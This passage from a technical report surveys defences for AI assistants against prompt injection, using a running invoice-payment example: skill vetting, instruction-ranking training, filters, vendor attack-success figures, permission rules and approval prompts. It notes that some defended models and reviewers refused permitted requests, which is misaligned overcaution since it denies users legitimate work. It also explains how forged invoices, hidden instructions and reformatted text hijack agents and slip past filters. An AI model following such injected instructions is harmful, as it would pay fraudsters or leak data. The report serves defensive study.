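**Pinned versions** tie an approval to specific content. The host stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the files, and refuses any version that doesn't match. Pinning protects the firm if a good skill later turns bad, and pinning the software that its scripts use would have stopped SafeDep's attack. But the firm would miss useful fixes until it approved a new version. With a remote connector, the firm can pin only the tool definitions, so the maker could still change what the "save file" tool does on its own server without changing the definition.

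How well **renewed consent** works depends on which changes trigger a request. If hosts had asked after every change, users would have had to review more than a third of the connectors in six weeks, and they might soon have stopped reading the requests. If hosts had asked only when a read-only connector gained its first tool for making changes, 21 connectors would have triggered a request. But this rule would have missed Dropbox, which went from three such tools to ten, including four that ChatGPT marks as destructive. A better rule would keep every new tool that can change or send data switched off until someone approves it, even if the connector labels the tool "read-only".

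Li and colleagues suggest asking for approval again when a change to a skill exceeds a threshold. The amount of new text would be a poor measure of change, since three added lines were enough to make the copied presentation skill steal documents.

Scanning is much better at finding known patterns than new ones. *SkillSecurer* (2026) describes a benchmark in which scanners based on fixed rules found only 21–35% of the attacks that work through instructions, while detectors based on language models found up to 98%. Results on live marketplaces are less encouraging. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that say they already use security checks. Its own scanner flagged 620 skills, 220 of which were not malicious.

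Language models also have trouble accounting for context when they screen skills. In Skill-Inject, models acting as reviewers recommended 88–99% of the clean skills and rejected most of those with injected instructions. Many of the models also rejected skills whose extra instructions the company's policy explicitly allowed.

None of these remedies recalls a skill that people have already installed. In the July campaign on skills.sh, the platforms removed the malicious listings within twelve hours of being told about them. Copies remained on other websites and on users' computers, because the Agent Skills standard has no way to send them a withdrawal notice. A firm that had installed one of these skills would need to delete its copies, check the assistant's instruction files for additions, and replace every password and key the skill could have read.

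## How well models and filters resist injected instructions

A firm can check a skill before installing it, but a supplier's email arrives while the assistant is working. To defend against hostile instructions in outside text, developers train the model to give that text less authority than the user's requests, and filters scan it before the model reads it. Neither defence changes what the assistant can do, so an attacker who gets past both can still use all six of the invoice assistant's tools.

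### Training a model to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to rank instructions by their origin. The model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to respond as if conflicting ones were absent. With the invoice assistant, the bookkeeper's request to "list the largest bills first" is compatible with the firm's instructions, so the model should follow it. If an email contains a request for the supplier records, the model should process the invoice and ignore the request.

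The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, and its robustness on their tests rose by up to 63%. The model also improved against types of attack that were not in the training examples, but it refused some harmless requests.

StruQ (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combined model training with ordinary software. A program puts the user's instruction and the outside text in separate parts of the prompt, with reserved markers between them. It deletes any copies of these markers from the outside text, so an attacker can't fake a boundary. The model then learns from examples in which the outside text contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. The software enforces the boundary, but whether the model ignores instructions in the outside text still depends on its training. In tests on small open models, handwritten attacks almost never worked, but attacks that a program had optimised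 against the model often did.

SecAlign (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) kept the separate parts and changed the training. For each example with an injected instruction, the model learned to prefer an answer that followed the user over one that followed the attacker. Attack success rates fell below 10%, even for attacks more sophisticated than those in training.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the models tested were far weaker than today's. Ranking instructions by source still has two weaknesses. Ye and colleagues found that models can mistake outside text for the user's, and a model that misjudges an instruction's source can't rank it correctly. A ranking also only settles conflicts between instructions, so it doesn't help with a forged invoice that contains no instructions.

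### Scanning text before the model reads it

A filter is usually a separate classifier that estimates whether a piece of text contains instructions meant to hijack the assistant. If it flags an email, the host can withhold the email or pass it to the assistant with a warning.

In Claude Code's auto mode, software reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter, which the company calls a probe, that scans files, web pages, command output and the results of outside tools before they enter the context. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning to the model to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request.

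This warning is advisory, because the model may read it and still follow the attacker. Withholding the email is enforced, but it depends on a classifier that can be wrong. Suppose the firm receives 1,000 harmless emails a month and the filter wrongly flags 1% of them. If the host withholds flagged mail, about ten genuine messages a month never reach the assistant, and some may be invoices that then go unpaid. If the host only adds a warning, the assistant can still process them. False alarms are a particular problem in this job because a genuine invoice is itself a request for money.

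*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) notes that attackers can also get past filters by changing the formatting, characters, word breaks or language of their text while keeping its meaning. A filter that looks for certain phrases is therefore fragile. The survey recommends converting text to a standard form first, checking its meaning as well as its wording, and combining the filter with a model that resists injected instructions and checks on the resulting actions.

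### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results of a comparison between Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs in July 2026. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each with an indirect injection, and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts. An attack succeeded if the assistant took an action that could do irreversible harm outside a test, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for passwords.

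| Model and setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% (0 of 720) |
| Anthropic's latest models without auto mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without automatic review | 19.03% |

Auto mode combines the probe with an automated reviewer that judges each proposed action. The test shows little about how much either adds for Claude. If the 0.09% success rate covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a fall from two to zero could easily be chance. Most of Claude's resistance in this test therefore came from the models themselves. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 137 successful attacks without automatic review and 42 with it, a reduction of about 70%. More than one attempt in 20 still succeeded with review.

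A result of 0 in 720 also does not prove that the true rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, a true rate of 0.4% would still produce no successes in about one in 20 tests of this size. The evidence is probably weaker than that, because ten runs of the same scenario are likely to have similar outcomes.

The main limitation is that the attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the comparison, so none of the models tested faced attacks tailored to its own weaknesses. Defences that did well on fixed sets of attacks have often failed once attackers adapted to them. It isn't clear which company the choice of Opus 4.7 favoured. Attacks that fooled one Claude model might work better on its successors than on a GPT model, or Anthropic might have trained the successors to resist that kind of attack.

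The browser tasks also left out safeguards that real users get from the two companies' own browser extensions, because Trajectory Labs gave both assistants the same simple set of browser tools. This omission may have affected OpenAI's results more, since its models did worse on browser tasks than on tasks where tools returned text. Anthropic describes the figures as measuring the underlying model, not every safeguard in a real product.

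The settings also differed slightly, with GPT-5.6 Sol running at its highest reasoning level and the Claude models at a lower one, labelled "high". Shortly before Anthropic published the figures, OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the results. Both companies have since released newer models.

### Other results from 2026

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. It published results for its three GPT-5.6 models in August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In October, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two later models. Cross (2026) reports the injection figures for GPT-6 Sol in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

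Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, gives results for adaptive attacks on coding tasks. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the injected text in response to what the model does.

The security company Gray Swan independently compares models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in models' training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the tracker's December results for prompt injection.

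| Test | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, direct injection, August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% |
| OpenAI, indirect injection, August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% |
| OpenAI, direct injection, October | GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% |
| OpenAI, indirect injection, October | GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% |
| Anthropic, adaptive attacks on coding tasks, June | Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% |
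| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09% |
| Gray Swan, success within 15 attacks, December | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

In OpenAI's tests, indirect injection worked far more often than direct injection. A more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant. Indirect attacks succeeded least often against Luna, the fastest model in the GPT-5.6 family, rather than Sol, the flagship.

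Gray Swan found that resistance varied very widely between models. Anthropic's models came close behind the two Gemini models, while Kimi and Nemotron, which have openly available weights, followed the injected instructions in most cases. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines may have no other safeguards, so it depends more on the model's own resistance. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

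The percentages from different tests can't be ranked against each other. Gray Swan counts a success if any of up to 15 attacks works. Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% would mean a success rate of about 0.16% per attack if the attacks were independent, but 2.3% per attack if every attack worked in a few scenarios and none worked in the rest. So Argon could be much more resistant than GPT-6 Sol or only slightly more, even before accounting for the different attacks used in each test.

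Results also vary with the way text reaches the model. The security company NeuralTrust reports that, in tests OpenAI published in June, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for connectors and 0.910 for function calling, where the developer defines the tools. A firm that looked only at the connector score could overestimate the model's resistance to injected instructions.

Long tasks may be harder to protect. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on complex office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and checks whether an attacker can steal data, install ransomware or change a system without permission. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It also says its benchmark is the only one known to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's figure of 2.5% contradicts this.

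### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker can send many emails, so the success rate for one attempt understates the danger. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Trajectory Labs measured a 0.09% success rate without auto mode, so *p* is 0.0009. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.9991^1000, or about 41%, which leaves about a 59% chance of at least one success. An attacker could make that many attempts with almost no effort by sending roughly four hostile emails per working day for a year.

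| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 2.87% | 25% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 5.83% | 45% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 19.03% | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at 1%, the firm would need a success rate of about 0.001% per attempt, or one in 100,000. Confirming that rate would take around 300,000 independent attempts with no successes, far more than the 720 in the Trajectory Labs test.

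Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the danger when the same few weaknesses account for most successes. For example, VentureBeat reports that in tests where Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through the screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The formula predicts a 79% chance of at least one success after eight attempts and near certainty after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Repeated attacks evidently kept failing in some scenarios. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards.

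The formula understates the danger when an attacker tests variations on his own copy of the assistant and sends the firm only the one that worked. The average over all attacks is then a poor estimate of that email's chance of success. Suppose both successful attacks on Claude in the Trajectory Labs test came from the same model and scenario. The average would still be 0.09%, but that attack would have worked in two runs out of ten. If its true success rate were 20%, sending it ten times would give an 89% chance of at least one success.

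The results of attempts against different firms can also be correlated. If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 firms that use the same assistant, the email may work at many of them or at none. At an average success rate of 0.09%, the expected number of successes is 0.9 whether or not the attempts are independent. But the successes may come in clusters, so a long period without incidents is weak evidence that an assistant is safe.

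A particular firm's chance of losing money depends not only on these figures but also on how many attackers target it, what its assistant can do, and whether another control stops the action.

### Whether several layers are enough

According to OpenAI, filters usually miss well-developed attacks. For example, an email may mention an audit that the firm is really conducting or one that an attacker invented. A filter often can't tell which, because both emails can use the same polite wording and neither needs to contain a suspicious command.

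Anthropic agrees that one layer isn't enough, but argues that "the two layers compound". In auto mode, an attack has to get past the probe and then lead the model to propose a harmful action that the automated reviewer classifies as safe and in line with the user's request. The reviewer isn't given the email, so the attacker's wording can't influence it directly.

The benefit depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. Suppose the model would follow 5% of hostile emails and the filter misses 10% of them. If these failures are unrelated, only 0.5% of the emails get past both. If the filter misses every email that would fool the model, the rate stays at 5%. Plausible lies are likely to fool both, since the filter and the model read the same text. A reviewer that sees only the user's request and the proposed action should share fewer of their failures. The fall from 19.03% to 5.83%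 for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that automatic review can help a model that is often fooled, but it doesn't measure how well a filter on incoming text works.

Chu's survey divides an assistant into seven layers, including its memory and its tools, and argues on theoretical grounds that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. A filter on tool results could miss hostile instructions that the host loads from long-term memory. It would also have missed AgentForger, in which the hostile text arrived as the user's own request. But many attacks pass through several layers. For example, a hostile email could enter through one tool and trigger a payment through another, so a control on either tool could stop it.

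Better models will probably reduce the risk further. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person does, but says that using one won't always be feasible or cost-effective. Even such a model could pay a forged invoice if it had no way to tell that the account number was false.

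## Permission rules: which tool, with which arguments

The host can use permission rules to check an account number that the model has no way of judging. A rule takes as input the tool, the arguments the model has filled in, and circumstances such as who is using the assistant and how much the assistant has already paid that day. The host then allows the call, denies it, or asks someone for approval.

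Several rules can match the same call. A safe way to settle conflicts is to let the most restrictive result win:

decision = the highest result among all matching rules, where allow < ask < deny

Deny rules override allow rules, and if no rule matches, the host uses a default. The order of the rules makes no difference. A new deny rule can only make the set stricter, and a new allow rule can't permit a call that another rule denies, so a firm can let employees add allow rules without weakening its own prohibitions. Some systems instead go down an ordered list and stop at the first match. In those systems, a broad allow rule near the top can cancel every prohibition below it.

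### Rules for the invoice assistant

The firm could give its host these rules:

| Tool | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail, read file, look up records | Any call | Allow |
| Save file | A new file in the invoices folder | Allow |
| Send mail | The recipient is a supplier's address on record | Allow |
| Send mail | Any other recipient | Deny |
| Create payment | The account belongs to a supplier on record | Allow |
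| Create payment | The day's total for that account would exceed €5,000 | Ask |
| Create payment | The account does not belong to a supplier on record | Deny |
| Anything else | | Ask |

Three payment calls show how they work:

1. **€1,240 to Miller's account on record.** Only the allow rule matches, so the payment goes out without interrupting the bookkeeper.
2. **€7,800 to the same account.** The allow rule and the €5,000 rule both match. "Ask" is more restrictive, so the bookkeeper decides.
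3. **€7,800 to a new account, from a forged invoice in Miller's name.** The €5,000 rule gives "ask", but the rule on unknown accounts gives "deny", so the host refuses. The model receives an error and can write to Miller at the address on record, as the firm's skill requires.

Because the limit applies to the day's total, the assistant can't avoid it by making two payments of €4,000.

The host itself has to get the supplier's account number from the accounting system. If it relied on the model to report whether the numbers match, a hijacked model could falsely report a match and bypass the limit. The rule also depends on the assistant having no tool for editing supplier records. If a connector update added one, an attacker could have the model put his account number in the supplier's record and then pay it.

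These rules still leave gaps. They check an email's recipient but not its content, and the assistant could pay a small bill twice.

Conditions on file paths and web domains are easy to get wrong. A rule that allows saving in the invoices folder should check the file's actual location, because a link inside the folder can point to a file elsewhere. A rule that allows any address starting with "supplier.example" also allows "supplier.example.attacker.test", which belongs to someone else.

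### How Claude Code and Codex apply rules

Claude Code combines rules with a permission mode, which sets the baseline for calls that the rules don't settle. Anthropic's documentation describes these main modes:

| Mode | What Claude can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Little beyond reading; most edits, shell commands and network access need approval |
| Accept edits | Edit files and run common file commands in the working folder |
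| Plan | Explore and propose changes, but normally not edit the source until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Whatever an automated reviewer lets through |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

In current versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode unless the user or organisation has chosen another mode. Deny rules block calls in every mode, including bypass. Ask rules still produce a prompt in auto mode.

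The "accept edits" mode permits more than its name suggests, including commands that move and delete files. Claude Code does check for links that lead out of the working folder.

An "ask" result needs someone to answer it. When another program runs Claude Code without a user present, current versions by default deny any call that needs approval, unless a rule, a hook or the program itself approves it. If the invoice assistant ran at night with the same default, the host would refuse the €7,800 payment to Miller, and the bookkeeper could deal with it in the morning.

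Settings can come from the user, the project folder or the organisation. A project's settings can't start a session in auto or bypass mode, which is a useful precaution because the folder may come from a stranger. But they can select "accept edits" for terminal sessions, which overrides the user's own default. Administrators can choose the starting mode for a whole organisation or switch auto mode off. According to Anthropic, Garner Health used these settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on hand-written lists of allowed commands.

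Codex's Full Access mode is roughly equivalent to Claude Code's bypass mode. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight hosts in April and July 2026 and found that developers were moving rules for the assistant's behaviour from prompts into configuration. Moving a rule this way makes it binding rather than advisory, provided the host enforces the configuration. Codex had also adopted Claude Code's names for hooks and could import its settings.

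Some hosts consider the syntax of shell commands (text commands to the operating system) when they check permissions. One line can join several commands, so a rule that examines only the beginning of the line could approve a harmful command that follows a harmless one.

### How rules become too broad

People often write allow rules to stop repeated permission prompts, and a broader rule stops more of them. For example, an assistant may test Python programs with a slightly different command each time. A rule for one exact command doesn't match the others, so the user might allow every command that begins with "python".

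That rule specifies a program but doesn't restrict its arguments. The Python interpreter runs whatever code it receives, and here the model writes that code. The rule therefore also allows the assistant to delete files, read passwords and send data over the internet. The sample skill that pre-approves every "python3" command has the same problem.

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had interpreter rules that allowed almost as much. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these two percentages are of all active users or only of those who had written a shell rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had allowed almost any command, and in the second, about 24% of all active users had.

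The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default. The figures cover programmers, whose commands vary much more than the calls in an invoice run. But the bookkeeper could make the same mistake by clicking "always allow" on a payment if the host remembers only the tool's name and not the account or amount.

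Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, so calls the rule would have allowed go to the automated reviewer. The suspended rules remain in the settings file and take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

### Rules written for each task

A fixed set of rules has to cover every task, so the invoice rules permit payments even when the bookkeeper has only asked which bills are due. Progent, a research system, creates separate rules for each request:

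1. A model reads the user's request and writes a list of allowed tools, with conditions on their arguments.
2. Software checks every tool call against the list and refuses calls that don't fit.
3. As results arrive, the model updates the list. For example, it can restrict a tool to the record that the assistant has just read.

For "which bills are due?", the list could leave out the payment tool. For "pay the Miller bill", it could allow one supplier.

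*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attackers' text in banking, travel, chat and office tasks. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent can tighten its rules on its own but needs the user's approval to widen them. This restriction is important because Progent updates the rules after the assistant has read outside text.

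The software enforces the list, but a model writes it and may misunderstand the request or omit a condition. Ma and colleagues also point out that similar requests can produce different rules. The host might refuse the bookkeeper a payment on Tuesday that it would have allowed on Monday.

### An allowed tool with an attacker's argument

If the bookkeeper has asked for a payment, the list of allowed tools has to include the payment tool. A hostile email could then lead the model to call that tool with a different account number, and checking only the tool's name would not catch the change. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) prevents this by specifying where each sensitive argument may come from.

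In their system, a model reads the user's request and trusted tool definitions, but no outside text. It writes permissions that limit how often the assistant may use a tool and assign each argument to one of three categories:

- **Fixed:** the value must match one in the user's request or a trusted record.
- **Derived:** the value must appear in the output of a particular tool during the current session.
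- **Free:** the assistant's model may choose the value.

Software checks each call against these permissions. Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, but a message from another source leads it to attempt the same payment to a different account. ToolFence blocks the call because the account doesn't come from the bill, even though the tool and the amount are as expected. The genuine payment uses up the permission, so a second identical payment would fail.

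If the initial permissions omit a step the task needs, a separate model reviews the proposed step and can grant a narrow permission for it.

On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to 0%. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. To find out how much the argument checks contributed, the researchers removed them in a test on Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3 70B:

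| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% |
| ToolFence without argument checks | 24.0% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% |

In a separate test, ToolFence accepted 5 of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task in which the user's request contained the attacker's account number, described as a new landlord's. The check accepted the number because it came from an approved source.

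A forged invoice could exploit the same weakness. A permission that requires the account number to come from the invoice would accept the forger's number, while one that requires it to come from the supplier's record would reject it. The firm's skill mentions both sources, so a model that writes permissions from it could choose the wrong one.

Attacks that spread hostile text over many records were also harder to stop. They succeeded against Qwen3-max 29.4% of the time with ToolFence, down from 76.3% without it. Such text can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, and the reviewing model may then approve it.

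### Measuring the access a defence leaves open

A low attack success rate doesn't show that the rules are tight, because the model may have ignored the attack. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a standard AgentDojo attack no longer worked on their assistant even without a defence, so no defence could have improved the result. They instead measured which unnecessary calls a defence would allow if a model proposed them.

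In one AgentDojo task, a landlord's notice announces a rent increase, and the assistant has to change standing order 7 to the new amount. The planted attack uses the same tool to try to redirect standing order 6 to the attacker's account. Ajar submits both calls to the defence, along with others the task doesn't need, such as checking the balance or reading the wrong file. If a defence changes its rules during a task, Ajar repeats the calls at each step. Ajar doesn't need an assistant to carry out the task, so an assistant's caution can't mask a rule that is too permissive.

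Each unnecessary call has a weight for the harm it could do. The weights range from 1 for a reversible action that affects only the user, such as reading a file, to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. The main score is called leakage:

leakage = total weight of the unnecessary calls allowed ÷ total weight of all unnecessary calls tested

A defence could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so Ajar also reports the share of required calls that it allows. The researchers generated 10,471 tests from 97 tasks. In separate runs, they measured how each defence affected the number of tasks an assistant completed. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the rules or judging the calls:

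| Defence | How it decides | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of tool names | Allows the tools each task needs, with any arguments | 35.5% | 100% | Not measured |
| Claude Code auto mode | A model judges each call | 30.1% | Not measured | −3.4 points |
| AC4A | A model writes rules once per task | 11.1% | 71.5% | −35.1 points |
| Progent | A model writes rules and updates them | 10.3% | 90.2% | 0 points |
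| CaMeL | Software tracks where data came from | 9.0% | 70.0% | −21.6 points |
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call | 8.1% | 96.1% | −11.3 points |

The list of tool names contained only tools that each task needed, yet it allowed more than a third of the weighted unnecessary calls, which is strong evidence for checking arguments too. Progent had similar leakage to AC4A but let the assistant finish many more tasks, so tight rules don't have to make an assistant much less useful. Progent's updates to its rules also helped, since leakage rose to about 16% when the researchers kept the initial rules unchanged.

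Auto mode's leakage is high partly because Anthropic designed it to block destructive actions and those aimed outside the user's environment. It may therefore allow a harmless call that the task doesn't need. Auto mode is also part of a coding assistant, but the researchers tested it on office and banking tasks as well.

The test can't reliably rank the four defences with leakage between 8% and 11%. Their margins of error overlap, and AC4A's leakage rose from 11.1% to 13.6% when the researchers repeated the test. AgentDojo's own scoring confirmed 27% of the labels that mark calls as needed or unnecessary. The rest depend on Ajar's rules for constructing the tests.

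### Removing one permission at a time

Ajar needs a benchmark with a known solution to each task. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, identify unnecessary permissions by experiment instead. Their system examines instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which may tell a coding assistant to do things that its task doesn't require. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model translates the file's instructions into separate permissions, such as reading an archive, running a transfer program and connecting to a server.
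2. The assistant carries out a task with all these permissions, and tests check the resulting program.
3. The system restores the project, removes one permission and runs the task again with the same instructions. It repeats this for each permission.
4. If the program passes its tests both with and without a permission, the system considers that permission unnecessary and flags the file.

In the running example, the task is to rename a function, but the instruction file tells the assistant to upload an archive to an outside server first. When the system blocks the connection to that server, the assistant can still rename the function, so the task didn't require the connection.

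Aletheia flagged all 314 hostile files in the evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. However, every run used the same renaming task, and permissions unrelated to the task are the easiest to detect. The method would not detect an attack that needs only the permissions that the real task requires, such as a payment to the wrong account.

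A firm could apply the same idea to its invoice assistant, but the result would depend on the invoices it chose. If every test invoice matched the records, the assistant would finish without sending mail, and "send mail" would appear unnecessary. Removing permissions one at a time can also mislead. If two tools can do the same job, each appears unnecessary while the other is available, though the assistant needs one of them.

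### Whether anyone can foresee every need

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats any tool call beyond the minimum needed for the user's request as privilege escalation, even if only its arguments exceed that minimum. Ji, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this minimum is often unknown in advance. For example, the assistant may have to open an invoice before anyone can tell whether it needs to write to the supplier. Ma and colleagues argue that fixed rules therefore don't scale to open-ended work, because whoever writes them would have to anticipate everything a user might intend.

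MetaPermit uses fixed rules that don't mention particular tasks. For each call, a model answers five general questions, including whether the action is risky, whether the tool serves the user's goal, and whether the user's request justifies the arguments. The rules then turn the answers into a decision. No malicious call ran in its developers' tests, and the decisions were 31% more consistent than when a model made them directly. But a model still has to make the hardest judgement, which is whether the request justifies the arguments. For example, "Process this morning's invoices" doesn't name an account, so the model has to decide whether the request justifies paying the account listed on a particular invoice.

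In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of restrictions that nobody had adapted to the work. They gave 12 coding assistants 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then under limits like those in many companies. The strictest setting allowed access only to listed web domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. The operating system and a network proxy enforced these limits, so the results apply only indirectly to allow, ask and deny rules.

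Under the strictest setting, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant, and average costs rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because the policy prohibited something they required. The other 82 could still be solved, but 32 of them needed a different solution from the benchmark's standard one. Average success fell by 15.8 points on those 32 tasks, but by only 2 points on the 50 where the standard solution still worked, a drop that could be due to chance.

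Much of the lost usefulness was therefore predictable. Before relying on new rules, a firm can run its normal procedure under them and see which steps fail. Explaining the rules to the assistant might reduce the losses further, because the assistants in this study learned about the limits only from error messages. Most of the additional failures occurred because the assistants ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. They seldom gave up early.

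ToolFence provides evidence that permissions should be able to grow during a task. Removing its procedure for granting missing permissions hardly changed attack success, but it reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed without any defence.

The objection is therefore stronger for a general assistant than for one that repeats a known procedure. The rules don't need to anticipate every case if refusals are easy to correct. For example, the invoice rules would refuse the first payment to a new supplier, because the accounting system has no record of the account. The bookkeeper would have to check the supplier, add the record and run the task again. This takes her a few minutes, whereas the firm may never recover a payment to a forger.

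Permissions that last only as long as a task would be narrower still. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, lists this as an open research question and warns that it could make assistants less convenient for recurring tasks. If the invoice assistant's payment permission expired after each run, the bookkeeper would have to renew it every morning and might soon do so without thinking. A standing permission to pay only known accounts, up to a fixed amount, would probably protect the firm better than a temporary permission to pay anyone.

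## Approval of actions by people and by automated reviewers

When the firm's rules return "ask" for the €7,800 payment to Miller, the user usually has to approve or reject it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 commercial and open-source assistants stopped during a task to ask a person for approval. Some hosts now pass the question to an automated reviewer instead, a separate model that decides whether the action may run.

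### What an approval prompt must show

Suppose the host asks the bookkeeper, "Allow the assistant to use Create payment?" The wording would be the same for a genuine bill and a forged one, so her answer would mean very little. To agree to a payment, she has to know what it will do, who will receive the money and what information goes with it. A better prompt could look like this:

```text
Pay €7,800.00 to Miller
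Account:     ends in 4471, matches the supplier's record
Reference:   "Invoice 2026-118"
Why we ask:  more than €5,000 to this account today
Undo:        not possible once the bank accepts the payment
```

As with the permission rules, the host should take these details from the tool call and the accounting system, not from the model's description. The host should run exactly the call she approved, and ask again if any argument changes.

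Shell commands are harder to present because their text often doesn't reveal their effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding assistants misusing files and found uninformative approval prompts among the causes of 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run.

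Even an approval request that shows the exact arguments can leave out what the user needs to know. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note leads the assistant to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The assistant then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all as expected, so the user can spot the problem only if she knows what the file contains.

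The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
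| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

According to the combined statement in the invoice example, the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. The volunteer had to decide whether this broke the instructions.

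Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the combined statement and 39 of 120 with the log, a difference that could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. The best prompt took twice as long to answer as the simplest one, and people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real users would probably do worse, because half the requests in this study were unsafe and the volunteers had good reason to stay alert.

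### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering many prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and published the results in August 2026.

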